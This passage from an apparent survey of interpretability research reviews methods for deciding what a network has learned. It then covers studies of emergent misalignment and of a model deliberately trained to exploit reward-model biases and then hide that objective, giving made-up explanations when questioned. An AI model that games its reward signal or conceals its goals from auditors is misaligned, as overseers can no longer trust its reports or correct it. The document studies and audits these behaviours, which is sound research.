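For the cheese channels, about 70% of the effect remained when the cheese hadn't moved. Mini and colleagues admit this is weaker support than they expected. They suggest they may have picked channels that affect the network's moves more strongly in general. Averaging over every square probably also hides some of the effect, because a corridor usually has only one sensible way to go.

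In 60% of mazes, moving the cheese made no difference to the network's most likely move, in some cases because the new position would have called for the same move. The network also tracks the cheese outside the 11 channels. When Mini and colleagues set one number in one channel to a high value, the network often headed for the matching spot in the maze. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, but putting real cheese at that spot worked better still, so other channels must also be involved.

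They also subtracted the network's activity with the cheese absent from its activity with the cheese present, and called the result the cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector as the network ran, the network mostly ignored the cheese. In the examples they tried, a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. So "hides the cheese at this spot" describes the effect better than the much broader "makes the network want cheese less". Even the narrower description isn't exact, because in a few mazes subtracting the vector and removing the cheese led to different behaviour.

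### One head, two narrow names and a broad one

Even a good intervention can lead to too narrow a description if all the inputs come from one task. This happened in GPT-2 Small with an attention head, a component that passes information from earlier words in a text to the current position.

Wang and colleagues studied how the model completes sentences that introduce John and Mary and then break off after words like "Mary gave the milk to". The right answer is "John", and several attention heads copy "John" to the output. Head L10H7 instead made "John" less likely, so heads like it became known as negative name movers. Other researchers studied repeated sequences of words and found heads that lowered the probability of the word that had come next the first time. They called this anti-copying, and it later became known as anti-induction.

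In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) examined L10H7 on ordinary web text and found a description that covers both. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the word's probability. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head suppresses "love", which makes "war" more likely.

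To measure how much of the head's work this describes, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head did except copy suppression. They then compared the damage with the damage from removing the head's direct effect on the output altogether:

$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

Here each $D$ is the average distance between the intact model's predictions and the altered model's. If copy suppression were all the head did, $D_{\text{kept}}$ would be 0 and the share would be 100%. The measured share was 76.9%, rising to 88.1% on the 1% of predictions that removing the head affected most.

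This kind of ablation is better than switching the head off for choosing between a narrow and a broad description, because it removes everything the head does except what the description covers. A researcher could score "suppresses names" the same way, but that description would presumably explain very little of what the head does on ordinary text, where most repeated words aren't names.

The test behind the 76.9% figure was stricter on one part of the description than on the other. When McDougall and colleagues restricted only what the head could write, 81.1% of its effect remained. When they restricted only where it could look, 95.2% remained, but this restriction was loose because it left the head's attention unchanged for the 5% of earlier words that the model predicted most strongly as the next word. The description therefore covers which words the head suppresses better than how strongly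 it suppresses them. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict exactly when the head will act, or how much.

A component can matter even if removing it does little harm, because other components may compensate. When McDougall and colleagues removed the heads that copy "John", later heads made up for part of the loss. L10H7 and one other head accounted for 39% of this compensation, because they had less copying to suppress and so lowered "John" less. Someone who measured only the final damage would have underestimated how much the copying heads normally contribute.

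### Scoring several algorithms for one task

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, used swaps to compare four descriptions of how a model solves a problem. They asked Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts. The four methods described all give the right answer every time, so testing the answers alone could not show which one Alpaca uses.

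Swaps should give different results under the two algorithms. Suppose one question is whether $1 is between $2 and $7, and another is whether $9 is between $3 and $8. The answer to both is no. If the model checks each limit separately, it should represent $1 as too low and $9 as not too low. Copying "not too low" from the second question into the first should change the answer to yes, because $1 is also below the upper limit of $7. If the model instead stores the two limits together as one range, copying the range from the second question into the first should leave the answer at no, because $1 isn't between $3 and $8 either.

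Wu and colleagues didn't know where in the model's activity to find "not too low", so they trained a rotation (a change of axes) to find a group of axes on which the swaps worked as the algorithm predicted. An algorithm's score is the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer the algorithm would give. They searched many positions and layers and reported the best score for each algorithm. They also tried random rotations to see what an algorithm would score by chance.

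| Algorithm | What the swap replaces | Best score | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | About 0.50 |
| Two checks | The same, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | About 0.50 |
| Midpoint | The point halfway between the limits | 0.70 | About 0.60 |
| Range | Both limits together | 0.72 | About 0.60 |

Alpaca answered 85% of the questions correctly, which largely determines how high these scores can go. The two algorithms that check each limit separately scored about as high as they could, while the other two scored only slightly above chance.

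The one-check algorithm also uses the upper limit, but only in its last step, and it doesn't specify where the model represents the result. Its higher score therefore doesn't mean that Alpaca ignores the upper limit. The algorithm is easier to satisfy because it specifies less about the model's internals, so choosing the description with the highest score would favour the one that leaves more out.

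Wu and colleagues also checked whether the rotation had found something narrower than "above the lower limit". They trained a rotation using only the limits $5.49 and $8.49, so it could have found "above $5.49" instead. It scored 0.95 when tested with the limits $2.51 and $5.51, compared with 0.94 for the original limits. In another test, they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No", and the score fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, so the swaps weren't just changing whether the model was about to say "yes". The swaps worked less well in the last few layers, which suggests that the model prepares the particular word there.

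These results are good evidence against the midpoint and range algorithms, at least in forms that a rotation could find. But Wu and colleagues tested only the algorithms they had thought of, and they note that even a description with a perfect score would be correct but "perhaps not the only correct abstraction".

### A rule or the history of particular tokens

A model can also get the right answers by learning which role each token usually plays, instead of a rule that applies to any token. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small models in which they could distinguish the two. Each problem showed three tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, followed by two new tokens, and the model had to complete the pattern. For example, the answer is "sun" after "cat dog cat, sun hat" and "hat" after "cat dog dog, sun hat".

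In some training sets, each token always played the same role. If "sun" was always an A and "hat" always a B, a model could learn those associations instead of the rule. Li and Webb then reversed the roles, so tokens that had always been A became B. The reversal should not affect a model that had learned the rule, but a model that relied on the associations should fail.

Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens that were trained with each token in a fixed role failed the test that reversed those roles, though they did well on new problems that kept them. Models with larger vocabularies passed the reversed test no matter how strongly each token was tied to one role. Like moving the coin in CoinRun, this is a behavioural test that uses inputs on which the narrow and broad descriptions predict different behaviour.

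Li and Webb intervened inside the model to test whether an internal representation of the roles controls its answer. They calculated the average activity at the third token in ABA examples and in ABB examples. To change the role on a new ABA problem, they subtracted the ABA average and added the ABB average in every layer at once. They then counted how often the model's answer changed to the one that ABB would give.

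After the intervention, the answer flipped 98% of the time in models whose tokens had no fixed roles, but almost never in models where every token had one. This is consistent with the idea that fixed roles lead models to learn associations. However, models with a vocabulary of 100, two rules and no fixed roles solved new problems correctly even though their answers flipped only 5% of the time. When Li and Webb trained models with the same vocabulary on ten rules, the rate was 95%. So a model can generalise to new problems without using the representation that the intervention targets, and its scores on those problems alone wouldn't reveal this.

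A 5% flip rate doesn't show what those models were doing instead. They might have represented the pattern at another position, or in a form that a difference between two averages doesn't capture. Li and Webb think the models relied on simple statistics about the tokens, and they found that the flip rate rose sharply if training continued long after the models had learned the task. It therefore matters when in training a description was made, because "uses token statistics" may be true of a model when its accuracy first levels off and false later, even if its accuracy has barely changed.

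Li and Webb also swapped activity between individual problems, which they chose in a way that other researchers could copy. They paired examples like "cat dog dog" and "dog cat dog", which follow different patterns but end in the same token. If swapping the activity at the third token changes the answer, that token's identity can't be the cause. This led them to three attention heads whose output depended on the pattern and hardly at all on the tokens in it.

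### Activity that the model never produces

A swap combines activity from two inputs, which may produce activity that no real input would. Suppose two numbers inside a model, plotted as a point, always fall within a circle of radius 1 centered on zero. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Combining the first number from the first input with the second number from the second input gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from zero and outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that something similar can happen with almost any shape. They also found such unnatural activity with three common methods, including the one Wu and colleagues used.

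This can make a wrong explanation look right. Grant and colleagues describe a tiny network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. One of its units computes

$$\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)$$

Natural A inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and natural B inputs are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit outputs 0 on all four. A researcher takes the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds it to the first B input. This gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), on which the unit outputs 0.5. The network then classifies the input as A, as she hoped, but only because of a unit that no natural A input activates. She has changed the answer without learning how the network normally reaches it.

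Li and Webb's role change also adds a difference between averages, so this objection applies to it. A flip rate of 98% shows that the change is enough to produce the other rule's answer. It is weaker evidence that the model normally produces that answer the same way. Their swaps between individual problems are useful partly because they don't rely on averages.

Unnatural activity isn't always a problem, because the unusual part of it may have no effect on what later layers compute. In that case, it may not matter for a claim about the model's final answer, but it does matter for a claim about the layer where it occurs.

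Grant and colleagues offer a partial remedy. When they train a rotation, they add a penalty that increases as the swapped activity moves away from natural activity with the same values. For example, a swap meant to produce "above the lower limit, below the upper limit" should result in activity like that on real questions where both are true. On Wu and colleagues' price task, a small penalty made swapped activity more natural without lowering the score. In an artificial task, the penalty also helped rotations work on classes they hadn't been trained on. But they warn that activity can be close to natural and still activate a hidden pathway.

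Another approach is to flag suspicious swaps automatically. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, records the normal average $\mu$ and spread $\Sigma$ of each component's activity and measures how far the swapped activity $a$ is from them:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

By default, the method flags any swap with a $D$ above 2. It then calls a flagged swap pernicious if its effect is at least a tenth of the difference between the original outputs, and harmless otherwise. Effect size alone doesn't justify these labels. A swap with a large effect may have worked as it should, and Grant and colleagues' example shows that we would have to trace the pathway to find out. The threshold also needs adjusting, because $D$ increases with the number of values in a component. With 100 independent values, ordinary activity typically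 has a $D$ of about 10, so a researcher should first check how often the method flags activity from real inputs.

Comparison swaps are a simpler check. In the maze experiment, activity from a maze with different walls could clash with the rest of the network regardless of where the cheese was. Such clashes should therefore contribute to both the 11% and the 40%, so this objection applies less to the difference between them than to either figure alone.

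### When several explanations pass

The rotation in Wu and colleagues' experiment is a simple mapping between a model and an algorithm. A more complicated mapping could capture information that a rotation misses, but it could also do some of the computation itself. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, a network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input. With no limit on the mapping's complexity, passing a swap test would therefore not be evidence for one algorithm over another.

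They showed that this can happen in practice with sentences like the one about John and Mary. The algorithm they tested finds which of the two names appears again later in the sentence, then outputs the other one. With a complicated enough mapping, the results of swaps matched the algorithm's predictions 100% of the time, even in language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

One reply is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. In Sutter and colleagues' largest model, the score for a simple mapping rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the score for the most complicated mapping was nearly perfect from the start, so the simple mapping looks much more informative. However, Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify preferring simple mappings, and some models may represent information in ways that no rotation can find.

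A better reply is to test the mapping on inputs unlike those used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for training and another for testing, their complicated mapping failed. Wu and colleagues had made a similar check with a randomly initialised model. Their method scored up to 69% on it, about as well as always giving the most common answer. That score fell to zero in all their transfer tests, such as the one with new limits, while the trained model's scores barely changed. The proof shows that a perfect mapping exists, but not that a mapping learned from a limited number of examples would work on new ones.

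Even with simple mappings, several explanations can pass a swap test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search thoroughly. They tested two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways of matching one of them to the network's units that scored perfectly on swaps, including some for each algorithm.

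They also worked in the other direction, first looking for parts of the network that could compute XOR alone and then interpreting them. They found 85 such parts, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. Preferring simplicity still left more than one candidate. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one.

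This problem is less serious for choosing between "comma" and "punctuation" than for claims like Wu and colleagues', which concern the steps between a question and its answer. Méloux and colleagues' explanations all predict the same output for every input, but differ on which steps the network takes or where. XOR has only four possible inputs apart from noise, so once a network gets those right, only its internals can distinguish the explanations. "Comma" and "punctuation" give different predictions for a huge number of sentences, so a researcher has far more ways to rule one out.

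Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Any of the 159 would do for predicting XOR. They acknowledge that large language models may not have the same problem, but they think anyone who believes this should explain why. There is some reason for hope, because when they trained a network to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations that passed fell with each added function, up to about four. A researcher with two surviving descriptions of a unit could therefore look for other tasks in which the model uses it and repeat the swaps there.

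## Describing what a language model learned from narrow training

Developers often fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Suppose that in every example the assistant writes code with a security hole. The model may have learned to write insecure code, to give harmful help of any kind, or to act as a malicious character. All three fit the examples, because a malicious character would probably write insecure code too. Telling them apart requires testing the model on requests unrelated to code.

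### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 exchanges in which a user wanted help with Python and the assistant supplied code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. When they then asked the model about other subjects, it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what people want from a model.

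To measure misalignment, researchers had another model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, then counted the coherent answers that scored below 30 for alignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports rates of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 preregistered questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the researchers picked the eight afterwards because the answers were interesting. The 6% is therefore a better guide to how the model answers questions that weren't picked for their results.

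"Writes insecure code" gives us no reason to expect unusual answers to these questions, so even a 6% rate of malicious answers shows that this description is incomplete. "Acts as a malicious character", taken literally, doesn't fit well either, since most of the answers weren't malicious.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models with unfinished sentences instead of questions. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 finished it with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but after training on insecure code it gave a plan to track the person down with a gun. "Training on insecure code makes models malicious" is still too broad a description, because only two of the 12 models showed the effect with both training seeds, and each had more than 200 billion parameters.

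### What the controls rule out

Betley and colleagues trained two more sets of models for comparison.

| Training set | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Misaligned on unrelated questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Help with a coding task | Vulnerable code, with no warning | Yes |
| Secure | The same help | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same vulnerable code | No |

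The secure set rules out the idea that any fine-tuning on code has this effect. The educational set is more informative because its answers are identical to the insecure ones and only the requests differ. The educational models did not become malicious, so learning to write vulnerable code is not enough to make a model malicious. The effect must depend on how the code relates to what the user wanted. This is consistent with both "gives people harmful things they didn't ask for" and "acts as a malicious character", since a well-meaning assistant could also write vulnerable code for a class.

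Later work weakened the evidence from the educational control. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same data and added context to the usual questions so that each seemed to come from someone preparing class materials. The educational models had given almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but with this context, 7.1% of their answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same context. For educational models based on GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%. So at least in GPT-4.1, models trained on openly requested code still learned the broader misalignment, but it depended on an educational context that the original questions lacked.

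The control failed altogether in a smaller model. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each set, the insecure models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational models did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The first training step did push the model towards misaligned answers slightly harder with insecure data than with educational data. This held for 69% of the groups of test prompts, but the difference was only about 7% of the push that both datasets had in common.

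The right description can also change during training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model every few steps and looked for the last copy that was no more misaligned than its secure counterpart. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, that was step 8 of 40, when the model had already learned 93% of what it would learn about writing insecure code. "Writes insecure code" was a fair description of the model at that point but had become a poor one by step 40. However, they counted a copy as no more misaligned if the difference wasn't statistically significant, and with 720 completions per model they could have missed a small effect.

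### Whether the questions are varied enough

Eight questions is a small sample, and most of them ask for an opinion or advice. If a model trained on bad medical advice then gives bad financial advice, only the topic has changed. Going from code to advice is a bigger change, and perhaps only that should be called "broad".

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote training sets in a different format without changing their content. They turned bad medical advice into functions that return the same advice, and insecure code into chatty recommendations. Training on the code version produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. Much of the apparent breadth therefore came from the training examples and the test sharing a format.

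They also measured how far 822 test prompts lay from the training data, using the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. The closer a prompt was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answers were, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training set. That figure overstates the relationship a little, because they averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. Still, the pattern suggests that breadth is a matter of degree. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in models trained to stop refusing requests in one domain. Refusals fell in other domains too, especially those that the model's earlier layers represented similarly to the trained domain.

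A single rate also hides which behaviours changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested each with 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out items from the domain of the training data. If a model showed a behaviour at rate $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ after, they scored the change as

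$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

so a model that went from deceiving 60% of the time to 80% would score 0.5, because it covered half the distance to the worst possible rate.

The eight original questions were quite a good measure of how much a model had changed overall, with a correlation of 0.84, but were much worse at showing what had changed, leaving 40.5% of the variation in the models' profiles unexplained. Of the pairs of models with the same rate on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Training on insecure code produced a rate of zero on those questions, averaged over the eight models, yet discrimination rose by 0.18.

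Deception rose in every model. In Gemma-4-31B it rose by 0.425 on average, while none of the other seven behaviours rose by more than 0.07, so "became more deceptive" describes that model better than "became malicious". It would also suit the original experiment, since handing over vulnerable code without a warning is a kind of deception. Schreiber and Goldstein also found their largest effect in GPT-4o on deception. But the models in Domingues and colleagues' study gave deceptive answers to about half or more of the test items before any fine-tuning, so deception could reach a high score with a smaller rise than the other behaviours would need. The study also trained each combination only once.

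### A malicious character inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked inside the model for something that matched the broad description. They first showed that training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects had the same effect as training on insecure code. After training on wrong car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

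They then took a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, trained on GPT-4o's activity, and compared each latent's average activation before and after fine-tuning. They kept 1,000 latents that had become more active and steered the model by adding each one's direction to the model's activity. Ten had especially strong effects. Adding their directions made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them made the misaligned models behave better.

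The most powerful latent was latent 10, named the "toxic persona" latent. In ordinary text it activates most on quotations from morally dubious characters, and in chats it activates on prompts that try to get around a model's rules by giving it a character to play. Its activation separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. It also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though models trained on that data still scored zero on the misalignment test.

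This is good evidence against "writes insecure code", because that description doesn't explain why a latent about villains would become more active. The evidence for one malicious character is weaker. Several of the other nine latents concern sarcasm, and the latents have different effects. Steering with latent 10 produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm latent did produce factual errors. Models trained on different data also misbehaved in different ways, and no single latent reproduced any model's pattern. Several bad characters would fit these results better than one. Like other interventions that add a direction, steering can also produce unnatural activity.

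The result carries over to other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar latents in four open models, and steering with a single latent made as many as 62% of answers misaligned.

The most active latents needn't be the ones that cause the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore ranked latents by an estimate of their effect. Let $a$ be the model's activity at some word of the prompt, $\bar{a}$ its average over many prompts, $d$ a latent's direction, and $g$ the rate at which the model's error on a given answer grows as the activity changes. The latent's attribution is

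$$\delta = -(g \cdot d)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d\big)$$

which is large when the latent is unusually active and its activity makes that answer more likely. They calculated it for misaligned and aligned answers to the same prompts and took the difference.

They did this for a model trained on wrong health information, and for another that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same latent ranked first for both. It fires on heated political argument, and steering with it produced aggressive, incendiary text, so they called it "provocative". It raised misalignment by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%. A villain and a flatterer are very different characters, so "malicious character" may be too narrow a name for what this latent contributes, whereas "goes over the top" covers both. To test that label, one could check whether the latent also increases harmless extravagance,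 such as wild praise for a sandwich.

### A direction that doesn't carry over

If fine-tuning on different bad data teaches the same broad lesson, the resulting models should represent it in similar ways. Soligo, Turner and colleagues reported that they do in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, presented at the ICML conference in July 2025. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct through nine small add-ons, each able to change the model's activity along only one direction, and extracted a direction for misalignment from the result. Removing that direction also reduced misalignment in models they had trained on different data with larger add-ons. Even with such small add-ons, the first model had learned something broad and something narrow, since six of the add-ons contributed to misalignment in general while two worked only in the domain of the training data.

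Li and colleagues tried the same thing with training data in different formats. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar, at 0.77. The direction from the insecure-code model had a similarity of −0.04 to the medical one, so the two had almost nothing in common. They then removed each direction from the medical model:

| Direction removed from the medical model | Misaligned answers |
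|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| Its own | 1.30% |
| The insecure-code model's | 15.28% |

Removing the insecure-code model's direction more than tripled the misalignment that the removal was supposed to reduce. This is strong evidence against the claim that all such models share a single direction, since one counterexample is enough to disprove it. The narrower claim, that models trained on bad advice share one, is unaffected. The increase is still unexplained, because removing an unrelated direction should have made little difference. Removing a few random directions would show how easily this model's behaviour gets worse.

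Li and colleagues also argue that these models haven't become evil characters. They compared them with ordinary models instructed to be evil. Across four models, the fine-tuned versions were consistently less malicious on prompts farther from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75 between distance and malice. The average for the instructed versions was −0.08, but results varied widely between models. In Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 with the instruction and −0.65 with fine-tuning, so the test didn't distinguish the two. A character can also be more pronounced on some prompts than on others, so a gradual decline in malice doesn't rule one out.

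Nadaf's experiments support the idea that a shared character existed in the model before fine-tuning. He gave the original Qwen model the same text twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as careful, and recorded how its activity differed. The differences were similar across four subjects, including code. When he removed the shared part of these differences throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size had no effect. Adding the shared part to the original model made up to 45.4% of answers misaligned. However, removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the model may have avoided becoming broadly misaligned only because it learned very little from the examples.

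### Whether the model could have learned only the narrow lesson

A model that learned the broad lesson may have had no easy way to learn only the narrow one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) looked for a way by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with a range of learning schedules, which set how the size of the training steps changes over time. Some schedules repeatedly raised and lowered the step size, which can move a model from one solution to another.

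They looked for pairs of runs in which one run both fitted the financial data better and was better aligned on other subjects, but no run stood out. The largest alignment gap in such pairs shrank steadily as they added test questions, as one would expect if the gaps were mostly chance. In general, the better a run fitted the financial data, the more misaligned it became on other subjects.

This fits earlier work by Soligo's team, which found that training reaches the general solution more easily than the narrow one. It is also what we would expect if training favors simple rules. But a learning schedule changes only how training searches for a solution, and Zhang and colleagues tested this on one model and one dataset. They acknowledge that their runs may all have reached the same solution.

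Changing the training objective can narrow what a model learns. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each with a trigger such as a particular date or code in the system message. Adding a penalty for changing the model's default character confined the misbehaviour more closely to conversations with the trigger, where the model still misbehaved about as much as before. So a narrower solution existed in that case, though it was tied to a trigger rather than a subject.

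How far a lesson spreads also depends on which parts of the model the training changes. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares misbehaviour inside and outside the training domain for five models, and finds that the two rise together along nearly the same line whatever the training settings. But less of the misbehaviour spread when the fine-tuning could change only the model's later layers. Finding that a model learned a broad lesson therefore doesn't show that the data forced it to.

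### Old bird names

Narrow training can change a model's behavior more broadly even when what it teaches is harmless. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 names from an 1838 book, all of which have gone out of use. "Uses old bird names", "uses old-fashioned words" and "answers as if it were the nineteenth century" all fit the data perfectly. The model took on a nineteenth-century character when asked general questions, which supports the third description.

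In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) repeated this in smaller models, where the effect is weaker. They put the name Michael in front of every request that had an old bird name as its answer. After training on 600 such examples, Qwen3-8B answered general questions from "Michael" in a nineteenth-century manner only 8.1% of the time. They then added 20,000 examples in which James or Alice asked for a bird and got a name still in use. The rate for Michael rose to 71.9%, even though old bird names were now a much smaller share of the training data, and the rate for other names stayed low.

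Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. In the original examples, the request for a bird and the name Michael always occur together, so the old-fashioned style could belong to either. Suppose they have strengths $t$ and $m$ in the model's activity, and training looks for the smallest weights that together produce the style. The share of the style that goes to the name is then

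$$\frac{m^2}{t^2 + m^2}$$

If the request is three times as strong as the name, the name's share is only a tenth, and Michael's questions about other subjects barely elicit the style. The added examples contain the request without the style, so the request's share has to fall to zero and the name gets the full share.

The added examples made the condition narrower and the behaviour broader. The model no longer uses old bird names for everyone who asks for a bird, but it answers anything Michael asks like a Victorian. A description of what a model learned therefore needs to state both how broad the behaviour is and how broad the circumstances that trigger it are. These need separate tests, because testing one doesn't establish the other.

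Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern with harmful data. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. When they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chats, the model looked safe until they asked for answers in the form of a Python string. With 90% insecure code, 25% of its answers were misaligned when they asked for that format, compared with under 0.4% when they didn't. Someone testing for a broad lesson may miss it if none of the test questions resemble the training data.

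### A hidden objective

The insecure-code researchers found the broad lesson by accident, but in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues deliberately built a model with a broad goal and had four teams try to discover it. The goal concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and so shape what it learns to write.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* and repeat it with Llama 3.3 70B. They first train the model on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. For example, reward models are said to score recipes higher for containing chocolate, even when chocolate makes no sense, and to score responses lower for advising the user to see a doctor. The researchers then reward the model for exploiting all but five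 of these biases. Finally, they train it to hide what it is doing.

A model that puts chocolate in a salad dressing and never advises anyone to see a doctor might have a list of separate habits, or it might do these things to please the reward model. The two descriptions predict the same behaviour on the biases that training rewarded, but they differ on the five held-out biases. *Diff Mining* (2026) quotes one of these, that reward models prefer Spanish answers that contain a colour word. A model with only a habit of adding chocolate would have no reason to mention colours in Spanish, but one that wants to please the reward model would, provided it remembers the documents that describe this bias.

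The original model exploited some of the held-out biases. How much this favours the broad description depends on how many. Suppose a model that wants to please the reward model has an 80% chance of exploiting any one of them more after training, since it may miss some opportunities. A model with a list of habits might have a 20% chance, through luck or because a held-out bias resembles a trained one. If $k$ of the five increase, the likelihood ratio in favour of the broad description is

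$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.2}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{0.2}{0.8}\right)^{5-k} = 4^{\,2k-5}$$

The evidence favours the broad description by a factor of 1,024 if all five biases increase, but by only 4 if three do. If two do, it favours the list of habits by a factor of 4. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each bias with 100 prompts, which makes each rate more precise but leaves only five cases. If some of the biases resemble each other, they provide less evidence than five independent cases would.

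The comparison should also start from a model that has only read the documents, because that model already exploits the biases to some extent. The test is whether further training on the other biases raises its rate of exploiting the held-out ones. In the replication, training on pairs of better and worse answers raised that rate, but training only on the better answers lowered it, even while raising the rate on the trained biases. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that some of the better answers didn't use a held-out bias where they could have, and so taught the model not to use it. The model trained only on better answers is closer to having a list of habits, even though both models had read the same documents.

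The documents covered the held-out biases too, so a third possible description is that the model does whatever it has read that AI models do. To test this, the researchers gave models news articles announcing a preference that none of the documents had mentioned, such as a liking for bullet points. Some articles attributed the preference to a reward model, and others to someone else, such as a mathematician. Only a model that cares about reward models should treat the two differently. In the original model, which used Anthropic's Haiku, the difference in treatment grew by 11 percentage points over training. In the Llama model it grew only slightly, and chance could explain that. "Pleases the reward model" therefore has fair support as a description of the original model, but "exploits the biases it read about" is safer for the Llama replication.

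The evidence from inside the Llama model is suggestive at best. Sheshadri and colleagues found one latent that fires when the model quotes a country's population for no reason, recommends a film or encourages people to vote, and also when it reads the documents about the biases. This looks like a common cause of the behaviours. But the latent also fires on chemistry and other technical writing, and they found it by looking through the 20 most active latents. *Diff Mining* compares which words the altered model favours relative to another model, and finds words related to at least a third of the biases. "AI" is among the top words, which points to the theme of the documents, but a model that had merely absorbed the documents might favour the same words.

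### Asking the model

A model that could describe what it had learned would save a lot of work. The Llama model came close to doing this before it was trained in concealment. When a user asked why it had given a probability both as a percentage and as odds, it attributed this to biases in the reward models used in its training, and it gave the same reason for adding a film recommendation. This broad description is more informative than the narrow "I like to give odds".

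But the model could have got this explanation from the documents. Sheshadri and colleagues' automated questioner got similar admissions from the model after it had read about the biases but before any training had rewarded it for exploiting them. An accurate self-description is therefore weak evidence here that the model can observe its own goals. A better test would use a model trained without any text that describes its goals.

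After the concealment training, the model called the odds "simply a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful". Its admissions fell almost to zero, even when the questioner knew the secret. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that the model admitted to exploiting biases 0% of the time when asked directly, though it exploited them as much as before. Marks and colleagues had some success by getting their model to write as someone other than the assistant. When it continued a text about an assistant with strange habits, 11.4% of the samples revealed something about the biases. This failed on the Llama model.

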